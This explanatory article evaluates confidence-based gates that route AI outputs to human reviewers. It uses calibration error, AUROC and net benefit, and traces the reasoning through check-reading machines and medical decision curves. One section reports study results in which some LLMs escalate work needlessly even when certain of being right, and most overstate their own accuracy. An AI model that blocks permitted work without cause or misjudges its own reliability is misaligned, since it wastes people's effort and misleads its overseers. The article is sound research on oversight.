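# Judging confidence-based escalation to human review by net benefit instead of calibration error

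## What is a confidence gate, and what does calibration error measure?

A confidence gate is a rule that accepts an AI system's output when the system's confidence is high enough and otherwise sends the output to a person. Sending an output to a human reviewer before it takes effect is called escalation. Gates are useful when an AI system handles far more cases than people could check and some of its mistakes are serious, as in content moderation, fraud detection and medical triage. They are meant to let people catch most of the errors while reviewing only a small part of the outputs. As evidence that a gate will work, researchers and vendors often report calibration error, a statistic that compares the system's stated confidence with how often it is right.

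A social media platform might use a large language model (LLM) to judge whether each post breaks its rule against hate speech. With a confidence gate, the model's judgment stands when the model is confident, and a moderator decides when it is unsure. YouTube describes a gate of this kind in its help pages. Its automated systems may act alone when they are highly confident that content breaks a policy, but in most cases they only flag it for a trained reviewer. A platform could instead have moderators check every judgment (review all) or none of them (review none). Both policies are simpler because they don't need a confidence score, so a gate should be judged by whether it does better than both.

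Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to more advanced AI enforcement, with people keeping the most complex and high-impact decisions. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that by November, Meta employees were telling the Guardian that the AI systems often miss nuance and take down posts they shouldn't, while some human teams had shrunk to half their former size. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans. Both accounts could be true. An average error rate doesn't show which mistakes a confidence gate would send to a reviewer and which it would let take effect unreviewed.

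### The parts of a gate

The model judges whether a post breaks the rule and gives a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that should rise with the chance that the judgment is right. (If the model gives a probability of 0.05 that a post is hate speech, its confidence in the judgment "not hate speech" is 0.95.) The gate compares the score with a cutoff, say 0.9. If the score is at or above the cutoff, the gate accepts the model's judgment, which takes effect at once as the final decision. Otherwise, the gate escalates the post to a review queue, and a moderator makes the final decision.

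The model and the routing can be separate pieces of software. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one AI model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and another system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a review team. A company can therefore make the gate better or worse by moving the cutoff or hiring more moderators, without changing the model or its scores.

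### Where the scores come from

An LLM writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability. These probabilities are the most direct source of a confidence score. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes their geometric mean, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 gets a confidence of about 0.74.

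The developer can also prompt the model for the probability that its answer is right and use that number as the score. Another option is to ask the model the same question several times and use the share of answers that match the most common one, so seven matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.7. Neither score is necessarily a good probability. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and that agreement is a coarse measure, since ten samples allow only steps of 0.1. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared 27 methods, of which 10 use token probabilities, 13 use agreement across samples and 4 use stated confidence.

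A developer who has past cases with known correct answers can also train a second model to predict the LLM's errors. Bachar, Levi and colleagues did this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026). Their predictor combines token probabilities, stated confidence and a flag for cases where the LLM finds the evidence or the policy inconclusive, and it estimates the probability that the LLM's judgment is correct. On English texts, it separated correct judgments from incorrect ones better than token probabilities did for all seven LLMs tested. On short videos in 12 languages, it did so for only three of nine LLMs. A trained predictor therefore may not improve on simpler scores, and it needs labeled cases, which they do not.

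### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

People often confuse three properties of a system that gives answers with confidence scores. The first is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. It doesn't depend on the confidence scores.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct outputs. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each should be correct. When scores are calibrated, one minus the confidence is the error probability (r), the chance that a given output is wrong. Real scores can be poorly calibrated. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, audited a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments. On ordinary traffic, when the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, on average only 49% of human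 raters had called it toxic.

Ranking is how well the confidence score places correct outputs above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, if you draw one correct and one incorrect output at random, the correct one will have the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every correct output scores higher than every wrong one. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, squeezing them all into the range from 0.90 to 1.00 without changing their order doesn't affect it, but may ruin the calibration.

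A system can have either property without the other. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a system that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its scores are of no help in picking out the errors. Yadav's comparison of moderation models on 435 comments shows the two properties parting ways in practice. Granite Guardian, an IBM safety model, had about half the calibration error of the toxicity classifier Detoxify (0.12 against 0.24), yet it was far worse at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.88. (The AUROC in this comparison concerns telling toxic comments from harmless ones, which is closely related to telling right judgments from wrong ones but isn't quite the same thing.)

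If a gate's confidence scores rank answers poorly, reviewers spend much of their time checking answers that were already correct. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated system that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate among the answers it gives to 5%, the system must withhold 52% of its correct answers, which a gate would send to reviewers instead. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found in the literature on factual questions, the share is still about 28%.

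### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, one sorts the outputs into groups with similar confidence and, in each group, compares the average confidence with the share of outputs that were correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

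Here n is the number of outputs, M the number of groups, |B_m| the number of outputs in group m, acc(B_m) the share of them that are correct, and conf(B_m) their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated system scores 0.

Suppose a model judges 400 posts. It gives 300 of them a confidence of 0.90, and 255 of those judgments, or 85%, are correct. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.60, and 70 are correct. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so

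ECE = (300/400 × 0.05) + (100/400 × 0.10) = 0.0375 + 0.025 = 0.0625.

On average, the stated confidence is about six percentage points off. The model is overconfident on the 300 posts and underconfident on the 100, and the absolute values in the formula keep those errors from cancelling. But ECE depends a lot on how the posts are grouped. With all 400 in a single group, average confidence is 82.5% and accuracy is 81.25%, so ECE falls to 0.0125 even though the model hasn't changed. For this reason, *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting ECE alongside a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence.

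Guo and colleagues did much to popularize ECE, which they took from a 2015 paper and used as their main measure of calibration. They found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than those of a decade before but much less well calibrated, and that a one-parameter adjustment corrected most of the miscalibration. Because ECE is a single number, it made networks easy to compare before and after the adjustment. The work was partly motivated by escalation, and one of their examples is a diagnosis network that should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. Vendors now promote the kind of model that Yadav audited by claiming that calibrated probabilities let software act when it is confident and escalate when it is not.

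Calibration is useful because it lets a manager choose the confidence cutoff in advance. If a confidence of 0.94 means a 6% chance of error, the manager can weigh that chance against the cost of a review. The error probability at which a review becomes worth its cost is the review threshold. With uncalibrated scores, the manager has to find the right cutoff by testing cutoffs on past cases.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can be computed without knowing whether anyone will review the posts. Lowering the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.5 changes which posts go to the moderators but leaves the ECE the same. The ECE also stays the same if a missed threat of violence does a thousand times more harm than a needless review, if tired moderators approve everything, or if the queue holds ten times as many posts as they can read. Because the formula includes none of these factors, a gate can be useless even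 if it is well calibrated, or useful even if it is badly calibrated.

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, object more broadly to grading a system's answers with one metric and its uncertainty scores with another, such as AUROC or ECE. They argue that evaluation should score the user's final decision to accept or reject an answer. Medical statistics already has a measure of this type, net benefit, which Fan and colleagues present alongside ECE in their review. Net benefit counts the right and wrong actions that follow from a prediction model at a given threshold and compares the result with treating every patient and treating none. If the action is reviewing an output instead of treating a patient, the comparison is between using a gate, reviewing every output and reviewing none.

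### The four possible results

Each output is either correct or wrong, and the gate either accepts or escalates it, so there are four possible results: a wrong output escalated, a correct output escalated, a wrong output accepted and a correct output accepted. To judge a gate by its consequences, we need to know how many of each there are and what each is worth.

Bachar and colleagues tested gates on about 900 judgments by the LLM GPT-4o-mini, 150 of them wrong, and priced a review at about 0.64 times a missed error. They report a cost of $127 for trusting every judgment, $138 for a gate that uses raw token probabilities and $38 for a gate that uses their trained predictor. The $38 can't be a total cost. If 150 missed errors cost $127, one error costs about 85 cents and one review about 54 cents, so the 148 reviews behind the $38 must have cost about $80 by themselves. The cost formula adds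 the price of each missed error but also subtracts that price for each caught error, so it counts every catch twice.

The reported totals imply that both gates caught about 100 of the 150 errors, but the token-probability gate took 339 reviews to do it. When each dollar is counted once, that gate cost roughly $224, far more than accepting every judgment without review. The trained gate cost roughly $123, about $4 less than that baseline. Reviewing all 900 judgments would have cost nearly $500.

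In moderation, people also don't always agree on what counts as a wrong output. The raters in Yadav's data often disagreed about sarcasm and coded language, and the audited model's confidence had almost no correlation (−0.04) with the level of disagreement. Errors are easier to define for invoices, because an invoice usually has one right accounting category.

So suppose, as an invented example, that a company's AI system assigns 1,000 invoices to accounting categories and gets 100 of them wrong. The base error rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong before any review, is 10%. The system states only two levels of confidence:

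| Stated confidence | Stated error probability | Invoices | Actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 6% | 200 | 80 |
| 99% | 1% | 800 | 20 |

The review cost (c) is $5 of a bookkeeper's time, and the error cost (L), the loss when a wrong category goes through, is $100. If the bookkeeper never makes a mistake, escalating an invoice always costs $5 and avoids the $100 loss when the category is wrong. Accepting an invoice costs $100 if the category is wrong and nothing otherwise. With a cutoff of 95%, the gate escalates the 200 invoices and accepts the 800. With a cutoff of 90%, it accepts all 1,000.

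## At what confidence is a human review worth its cost?

In the invoice example, a review costs $5 and a wrong category that goes through costs $100, so reviewing an invoice and accepting it cost the same on average when the error probability is 5%. At 6%, accepting costs $6 on average, so a review saves $1. At 1%, accepting costs $1, so a review wastes $4.

For any review cost c and error cost L, accepting an output with error probability r costs rL on average. A review by someone who never errs costs c. The review is worth its cost when rL is greater than c, which means

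$$r > \frac{c}{L} = t$$

where t is the review threshold. The same result follows from counting reviews. Among invoices that each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the bookkeeper finds one error in every 20 reviews on average. Those 20 reviews cost $100, exactly what the error would have cost.

If a wrong category costs $25, the threshold rises to 5/25, or 20%. Accepting an invoice with a 6% error probability then costs $1.50 on average, compared with $5 for a review. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a $50 review and a $1,000 error give the same 5% threshold as a $5 review and a $100 error.

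Since confidence is one minus the error probability, the gate can send an output to review when its confidence is below 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. If a review costs $5, the cutoff is 95% when an error costs $100 and 80% when it costs $25. Any cutoff implies a ratio between the two costs, even if the person who chose it didn't consider them. A cutoff of 90% makes sense if an error costs 10 times as much as a review, and a cutoff of 99% if it costs 100 times as much.

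The r in the formula is the true chance of error, which may differ from the stated one. In the invoice example, 80 (40%) of the 200 invoices with a stated error probability of 6% are wrong. If an error costs $25, a gate that uses the stated 6% accepts all 200 at an average loss of $10 each, when reviewing each one would cost $5. The threshold is higher than c/L if reviewers make mistakes or have more cases than they can handle, and L is usually harder to estimate than the cost of a bookkeeper's review.

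### Origins in check reading and medicine

C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1957 at the business-machine maker Burroughs, for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on checks and other documents. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine decline to name a character, which engineers call a reject option. In Chow's 1970 sequel, rejected characters go to special handling such as a second scan or "manual inspection". Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

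Chow assigned a loss to every combination of true character and machine decision. These losses could all differ, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. For each printed character, the machine works out the expected loss of every possible reading and of rejecting, and takes the option with the smallest. If all errors cost the same amount (Wₑ), all rejections cost the same (Wᵣ) and all correct readings cost the same (W꜀), the calculation reduces to a single threshold. The machine rejects a character when the probability of its best reading is below 1 − t, where

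$$t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}$$

If a correct reading costs nothing, a rejection costs c and an error costs L, Chow's rule rejects a reading when its probability of error exceeds c/L. Chow proved that, when the rule uses the true probabilities, no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate.

The 1970 paper is about how many rejections it takes to remove errors. A machine rejects some characters it would have read correctly, and their share of rejections grows as the threshold falls. With the threshold near 5%, the next 100 rejections remove about 5 errors and 95 correct readings. Near 1%, they remove about one error and 99 correct readings. The last few errors are therefore the most expensive to catch, and a company that wants almost no errors must pay for many reviews of correct outputs.

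Chow also showed that an engineer can calculate the error rate from the machine's probabilities, without finding out which accepted readings were wrong. That would save a lot of inspection, but it works only if the probabilities are right. The system in the invoice example gives each of 800 invoices a 1% probability of error, which implies 8 errors among them, but there are actually 20.

Doctors face a similar choice when they must decide on a treatment without being certain of the disease. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the use of thresholds in medicine to a 1975 paper by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Their treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treating a patient does more good than harm on average. It depends on the benefit (B) of treating someone who has the disease and the harm (H) of treating someone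 who doesn't:

$$\text{treatment threshold} = \frac{H}{B + H}$$

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it isn't very probable. They want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy to a patient with a suspicious lung lesion, because the treatment is toxic.

Pauker and Kassirer's formula for treating patients also applies to a confidence gate, with a wrong output in place of the disease and a review in place of the treatment. The harm H of reviewing a correct output is c, the cost of the review. Reviewing a wrong output avoids the loss L but still costs c, so the benefit B is L − c. The threshold is then c/(L − c + c), which is again c/L. For the invoices, H is $5 and B is $95, so the threshold is 5/100. Chow, Pauker and Kassirer all weighed the same two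 losses, from intervening unnecessarily and from failing to intervene when needed.

### When the two verdicts need different thresholds

In many tasks, the harm from an error depends on which verdict the system wrongly gave, but a single threshold treats all errors as equally harmful. In moderation, for example, allowing a threat of violence usually does more harm than removing a harmless joke.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, worked through an example on the Columbia River, where water above 18°C can harm migrating salmon. A model uses weather and river-flow data to judge whether the water is too warm on a given day. In their illustrative costs, an expert review costs 1 unit, a false alarm 3 and a missed danger 100. If the model's verdict is "safe", the only possible error is a missed danger, so a review is worth its cost when the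 chance of error exceeds 1/100, meaning confidence is below 99%. If the verdict is "danger", the only possible error is a false alarm, so the chance of error must exceed 1/3, meaning confidence is below about 67%.

No single cutoff suits both "safe" and "danger" verdicts. If the river managers set it at 95%, the gate would accept a "safe" verdict with a 4% chance of error, for an average loss of 4 units, when a review costs 1. It would also escalate a "danger" verdict with a 10% chance of error, spending 1 unit to avoid an average loss of 0.3.

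Both thresholds can be stated as probabilities that the water is dangerous. A review is worthwhile when that probability is between 1% and 67%. The gate accepts "safe" below that range and "danger" above it. Muric and Minton (2026) studied gates with a lower and an upper cutoff in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. They show that if the only aim is to get as many cases right as possible, reviewers should take the cases closest to 50%. The review range is then symmetric, like the range from 5% to 95% produced by a single confidence cutoff of 95%. Under Yu and colleagues' costs, the range extends much closer to the "safe" end than to the "danger" end, because a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

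Pauker and Kassirer reached a rule of the same shape in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which adds a diagnostic test to the doctor's options. The doctor should withhold treatment below one probability of disease, treat without testing above a second, higher one, and order the test only in between. Course slides from UCSF derive the lower threshold by finding the probability at which testing and not treating have the same expected cost. Let T be the cost of the test and B the benefit of treating a sick patient, and write C for the cost of treating a healthy one. The threshold is

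$$\frac{P(+\mid \text{healthy})\,C + T}{P(+\mid \text{sick})\,B + P(+\mid \text{healthy})\,C}$$

where P(+ | healthy) and P(+ | sick) are the chances of a positive test result in healthy and sick patients. A perfect test is never positive in the healthy and always positive in the sick, so the formula shrinks to T/B. With the river costs, that is 1/100, the threshold for reviewing a "safe" verdict. A reviewer who never errs plays the part of the perfect test.

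The comparison with medical tests also explains why a review is sometimes not worth its cost at any level of confidence. If an expert review of the river cost 3 units, as much as a false alarm, the managers would do better to skip it and raise the alarm whenever they were in doubt. An alarm costs 3 units if it is false and nothing if it is true, so on average it can't cost more than the review.

Separate thresholds are harder to use well than to derive. The 1% threshold for "safe" verdicts works only if the system can distinguish an error probability of 0.5% from one of 2%, and rare errors provide little data for learning the difference. Yu and colleagues trained an estimator of error risk on 1,195 days, and the river model had been wrong on about 8% of them. On 1,208 later days, their two-threshold rule cost 0.567 units a day, while Chow's rule, using the river model's own confidence, cost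 0.416. An automatic system with a cost-adjusted cutoff and no reviews cost 0.596, so the two-threshold rule saved very little. When they repeated the comparison with 12 different prediction models, the trained estimator beat Chow's rule on six. An organization whose errors differ greatly in cost still has good reason to set two thresholds, but it should test them on past cases before relying on them.

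### Which thresholds do language models use?

Many LLMs now work as agents, and often the model itself, rather than a separate gate, decides when to stop and ask a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured the confidence below which each of eight models escalates. The ideal cutoff is 1 − c/L, which they derive in the same way as above.

Four tasks drew on large records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. Each prompt described a case and added a hint about how predictable such cases are. For a loan, the hint might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After making a prediction, the model received it again in a second prompt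 and chose either to act on it or to escalate the case to a person.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used the hints to vary the evidence each model had about its own accuracy. For each model, they plotted the share of cases escalated against accuracy and fitted a straight line. They call the accuracy at which this line crosses 50% the model's implicit threshold. If a model followed the cost rule, its implicit threshold would equal 1 − c/L, so each threshold corresponds to a ratio of error cost to review cost. The last column of the table gives that ratio, calculated here from the published thresholds.

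| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right, according to the fitted line. No error cost could justify that. The line is a rough summary, since some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose, but the differences between models are too large for the fit to explain. The thresholds for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which come from the same company, are 38 percentage points apart. The larger model was the more cautious of the two in the Qwen family but the less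 cautious in the GPT-5 family, so size did not predict caution either.

None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't say what an error or a review would cost. But a company that changed only the model could get several times as many escalations or many more unreviewed errors.

To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints and recorded how often the model escalated. They then used the model's earlier curve to find the accuracy that corresponded to that escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 model-condition pairs, where a condition is a type of case, such as loan applicants with high credit scores. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

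The method is indirect and assumes that a model escalates for the same reasons with or without a hint. A missing hint might make a model more cautious regardless of its estimate of its own accuracy. Still, some gaps between estimated and actual accuracy were very wide. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimate was 38 points too low on one type of loan case and 27 points too high on one type of Wikipedia comment.

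Mixtral 8x7B was the most overconfident model on average and also one of the two most inclined to escalate. How sure a model is and how sure it needs to be before it acts are separate, so a company has to measure both. Overconfidence does harm by lowering the actual cutoff for escalation. If a model overstates its chance of being right by 10 points and escalates below a stated 95%, it escalates only when its true chance is below 85%, as if an error cost about as much as 7 reviews instead of 20.

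DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to make the models' escalation decisions fit a known cost. They told two of the models that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which means escalating is the better choice when confidence is below 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before choosing. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower expected cost.

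| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs given, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs given | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs given and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Part of the rise from 64.7% to 87.1% is unsurprising, since a model that isn't given the costs can match the best policy only by luck. Comparing the second and fourth rows is more informative, because the model is given the costs in both. Between those rows, reasoning added about 15 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 11 for GPT-5-mini. The reasoning figures are less precise because those runs used 50 cases per condition, against 250 for the others. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini made the higher-cost choice about one time in eight, although the prompt contained both numbers it needed.

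Fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, almost closed the gap. The examples taught Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy in the hint, multiply the error rate by the relative cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of one review. If the accuracy is 70% and an error costs as much as four reviews, the expected loss from acting is 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 reviews, so the model should escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested the trained model on all four tasks, using three wordings of the costs. It made the right choice every time in 11 of the 12 combinations and 98.3% of the time in the other. It did just as well on the film task, which wasn't in its training data.

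But the prompt had given the model its accuracy, which a real gate has to estimate. Without that figure, the share of right choices on the hotel and loan tasks fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. Even 84% overstates its ability, because the test included cost ratios at which almost any guess leads to the right choice. If an error costs as much as 50 reviews, the cutoff is 98%, and a model that guesses 80% will correctly escalate nearly everything. When an error cost as much as four reviews, the right choice depended on the model's real accuracy, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

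The training therefore taught the model to apply a threshold but didn't make it better at predicting its own errors. A company with a separate gate needs the model's scores to reflect the real chance of error. It doesn't need the model to apply the threshold, since software can compare a score with 1 − c/L in one line of code.

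## How is the net benefit of a gate calculated and read?

A company uses the review threshold to decide whether a single output is worth reviewing. A gate makes that decision for thousands of outputs and gets some wrong. Net benefit counts the errors the gate sends to reviewers and subtracts the wasted reviews, after converting both into the same unit. Its core formula comes from an 1884 dispute about tornado forecasts.

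### From tornado warnings to treatment decisions

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. The percentage of correct forecasts gives a missed tornado the same weight as a false alarm, so where tornadoes are rare, a forecaster can score well by never giving a warning.

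The logician C. S. Peirce joined the dispute with a short paper in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (1884). It included a formula for the average profit per prediction. If each correct warning brings a benefit B and each false alarm does a harm H, then

$$\text{average profit} = \frac{TP}{n}\,B - \frac{FP}{n}\,H$$

where TP (true positives) is the number of correct warnings, FP (false positives) the number of false alarms and n the number of forecasts. Murphy thinks this may have been the first mathematical treatment of what weather forecasts are worth.

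Suppose a correct warning does ten times as much good as a false alarm does harm. Finley's 28 correct warnings are then worth 280 false alarms, and subtracting the 72 actual false alarms leaves a profit of 208. Never forecasting a tornado has a profit of zero. Forecasting one every time would have caught all 51 tornadoes but produced 2,752 false alarms, for a loss of 2,242. Finley's forecasts had the highest profit of the three, even though they were less accurate than never forecasting a tornado.

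Doctors can rarely put numbers on B and H. It is hard to say what finding a cancer early is worth, or how much harm a needless biopsy does. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, got around this by using the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. That threshold implies how the patient weighs the two outcomes against each other, and the formula needs only their ratio. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, set out the connection to Peirce. Dividing the average profit by B leaves the ratio H/B, and since the treatment threshold t is H/(B + H), that ratio equals t/(1 − t). The result is

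$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

where TP is now the number of treated patients who have the disease, FP the number of treated patients who don't, and n the number of all patients, treated or not.

The fraction t/(1 − t) is the odds at the threshold, and it serves as an exchange rate between needless treatments and missed cases. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, which means a threshold of 10%. One of those 10 biopsies finds the cancer and nine are needless, so each needless biopsy counts as one-ninth of a cancer found, which is 0.1/0.9. Vickers and colleagues compare this to a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, and must convert one currency into the other to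 work out the profit.

The result is in units of true positives. A policy with a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as one that finds 7 patients with the disease in every 100 and treats nobody needlessly, though the first policy may find more than 7 and also treat some healthy people.

### From patients to AI outputs

In decision curve analysis, an intervention can be any action that someone would take because of a high predicted risk, including further tests. A human review of an AI output fits that description. The other terms translate as follows:

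| In medicine | For a confidence gate |
|---|---|
| The patient has the disease | The output is wrong |
| Predicted risk of disease | Stated error probability |
| Treatment | Human review |
| True positive | Wrong output escalated |
| False positive | Correct output escalated |
| Prevalence of the disease | Base error rate |
| Treat all, treat none | Review all, review none |

Vickers and Elkin wrote about patients, but the arithmetic of their formula is the same when the event is an AI error.

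It also gives an amount of money. For reviewers who never err, the benefit B is L − c (the error cost minus the review cost) and the harm H is c, so compared with no review at all, a gate saves

$$\frac{TP}{n}(L-c) - \frac{FP}{n}\,c$$

per case. As in the medical formula, dividing by B gives the net benefit, so multiplying the net benefit by L − c gives the money saved per case.

In the invoice example, c is $5 and L is $100, so the threshold is 5% and the odds are 1 to 19. (An error costs as much as 20 reviews, but catching it uses up one review, which leaves 19.) The gate escalates 200 of the 1,000 invoices, of which 80 are wrong and 120 are correct:

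$$\frac{80}{1000} - \frac{120}{1000} \times \frac{1}{19} = 0.0737$$

That is 73.7 net errors caught per 1,000 invoices, worth $7,000 at $95 each. The company's total costs fall by the same amount. Without review, the 100 errors cost $10,000. With the gate, the company pays $1,000 for reviews and $2,000 for the 20 errors that get through.

Reviewing everything catches all 100 errors but also spends a review on each of the 900 correct invoices:

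$$\frac{100}{1000} - \frac{900}{1000} \times \frac{1}{19} = 0.0526$$

This policy saves $5,000. Reviewing nothing has a net benefit of zero, because it catches no errors and wastes no reviews. The gate is the best of the three policies at these costs.

The highest possible net benefit is the base error rate, here 0.1, which a gate could reach only by escalating every wrong output and nothing else. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, suggest dividing by this maximum to make net benefit easier to interpret. The gate achieves 74% of the maximum, and reviewing everything achieves 53%.

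If a company already reviews every output, it may care more about how much work the gate saves. Vickers and colleagues recommend expressing the difference in net benefit as interventions avoided, by dividing it by the odds at the threshold. For the invoices, the difference is 21.05 net errors per 1,000 and the odds are 1/19, which gives 400 reviews avoided. The gate is therefore as good as a policy that cuts 400 reviews without missing any errors. It cuts 800 reviews, 780 of them of correct invoices, but misses 20 errors. Each missed error offsets 19 avoided reviews, so the 20 errors offset 380 of the 780 and leave 400.

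### Reading the curve

A company often has only a rough idea of what an error costs, so it doesn't know its exact threshold. A decision curve plots the net benefit of each policy over a range of thresholds. The table gives points on the curves for the invoice example, in net errors caught per 1,000 invoices. A review always costs $5, and the gate escalates an invoice when its stated error probability is above the threshold.

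| Review threshold | Cost of an error | Gate | Review all | Review none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1,000 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| 2% | $250 | 77.6 | 81.6 | 0 |
| 5% | $100 | 73.7 | 52.6 | 0 |
| 8% | $62.50 | 0 | 21.7 | 0 |
| 20% | $25 | 0 | −125.0 | 0 |

The line for "review none" is flat at zero. The line for "review all" starts near the base error rate and falls as wasted reviews count for more. It reaches zero when the threshold equals the base error rate, which is 10% for the invoices. Above that threshold, reviewing everything is worse than reviewing nothing.

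A reader of the chart picks a threshold and compares the policies' net benefit there. At a threshold of 2%, reviewing everything has a net benefit of 81.6, or $20,000, and the gate has 77.6, or $19,000. Reviewing the 800 invoices that the gate accepts would cost $4,000 and prevent $5,000 of losses, because 2.5% of them are wrong. The gate beats reviewing everything only at thresholds above 2.5%.

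At a threshold of 8%, the gate escalates nothing, because no invoice has a stated error probability above 6%. Its net benefit falls to zero, and reviewing everything is again better than using the gate. A gate with its cutoff fixed at 95% confidence would still escalate the 200 invoices, for a net benefit of 69.6. In a decision curve, the threshold normally determines both which cases get the intervention and how much weight a false positive gets. With a fixed cutoff, it determines only the weight. A company should therefore plot the net benefit of the gate it intends to run.

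Decision curves are most useful when people disagree about costs. If managers think an error costs between $90 and $180, the threshold is between 2.8% and 5.6%. The gate is the best policy throughout that range, so they don't need to settle on a figure. They do need to if the cost might be as high as $250, because the best policy changes within the wider range. Kerr and colleagues note that when everyone agrees on the costs, a single point on the curve is enough.

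The range of thresholds has to come from what people could reasonably want. Vickers and colleagues stop their prostate biopsy curve at 20% because they think no patient or doctor should demand a higher risk of dangerous cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. A model has no practical use if it helps only at thresholds nobody would choose. A later paper, *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023), describes a real case with two prostate cancer models. One ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated. Doctors couldn't tell from this whether to use either model. The decision curves showed that neither was better than a biopsy for every man with a raised blood marker unless the threshold was above 30%, and few men would wait for a risk that high.

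Net benefits at different thresholds can't be compared directly, because the value of a caught error changes with the threshold. The gate's net benefit is 77.6 at a threshold of 2% and 73.7 at 5%, but the gate saves $19,000 at 2% and only $7,000 at 5%, because each caught error saves $245 at the lower threshold and $95 at the higher one. Even two gates with the same net benefit at the same threshold can save different amounts. If a review cost $12.50 and an error $250, the threshold would still be 5% and the net benefit 73.7, but the gate would save $17,500 instead of $7,000.

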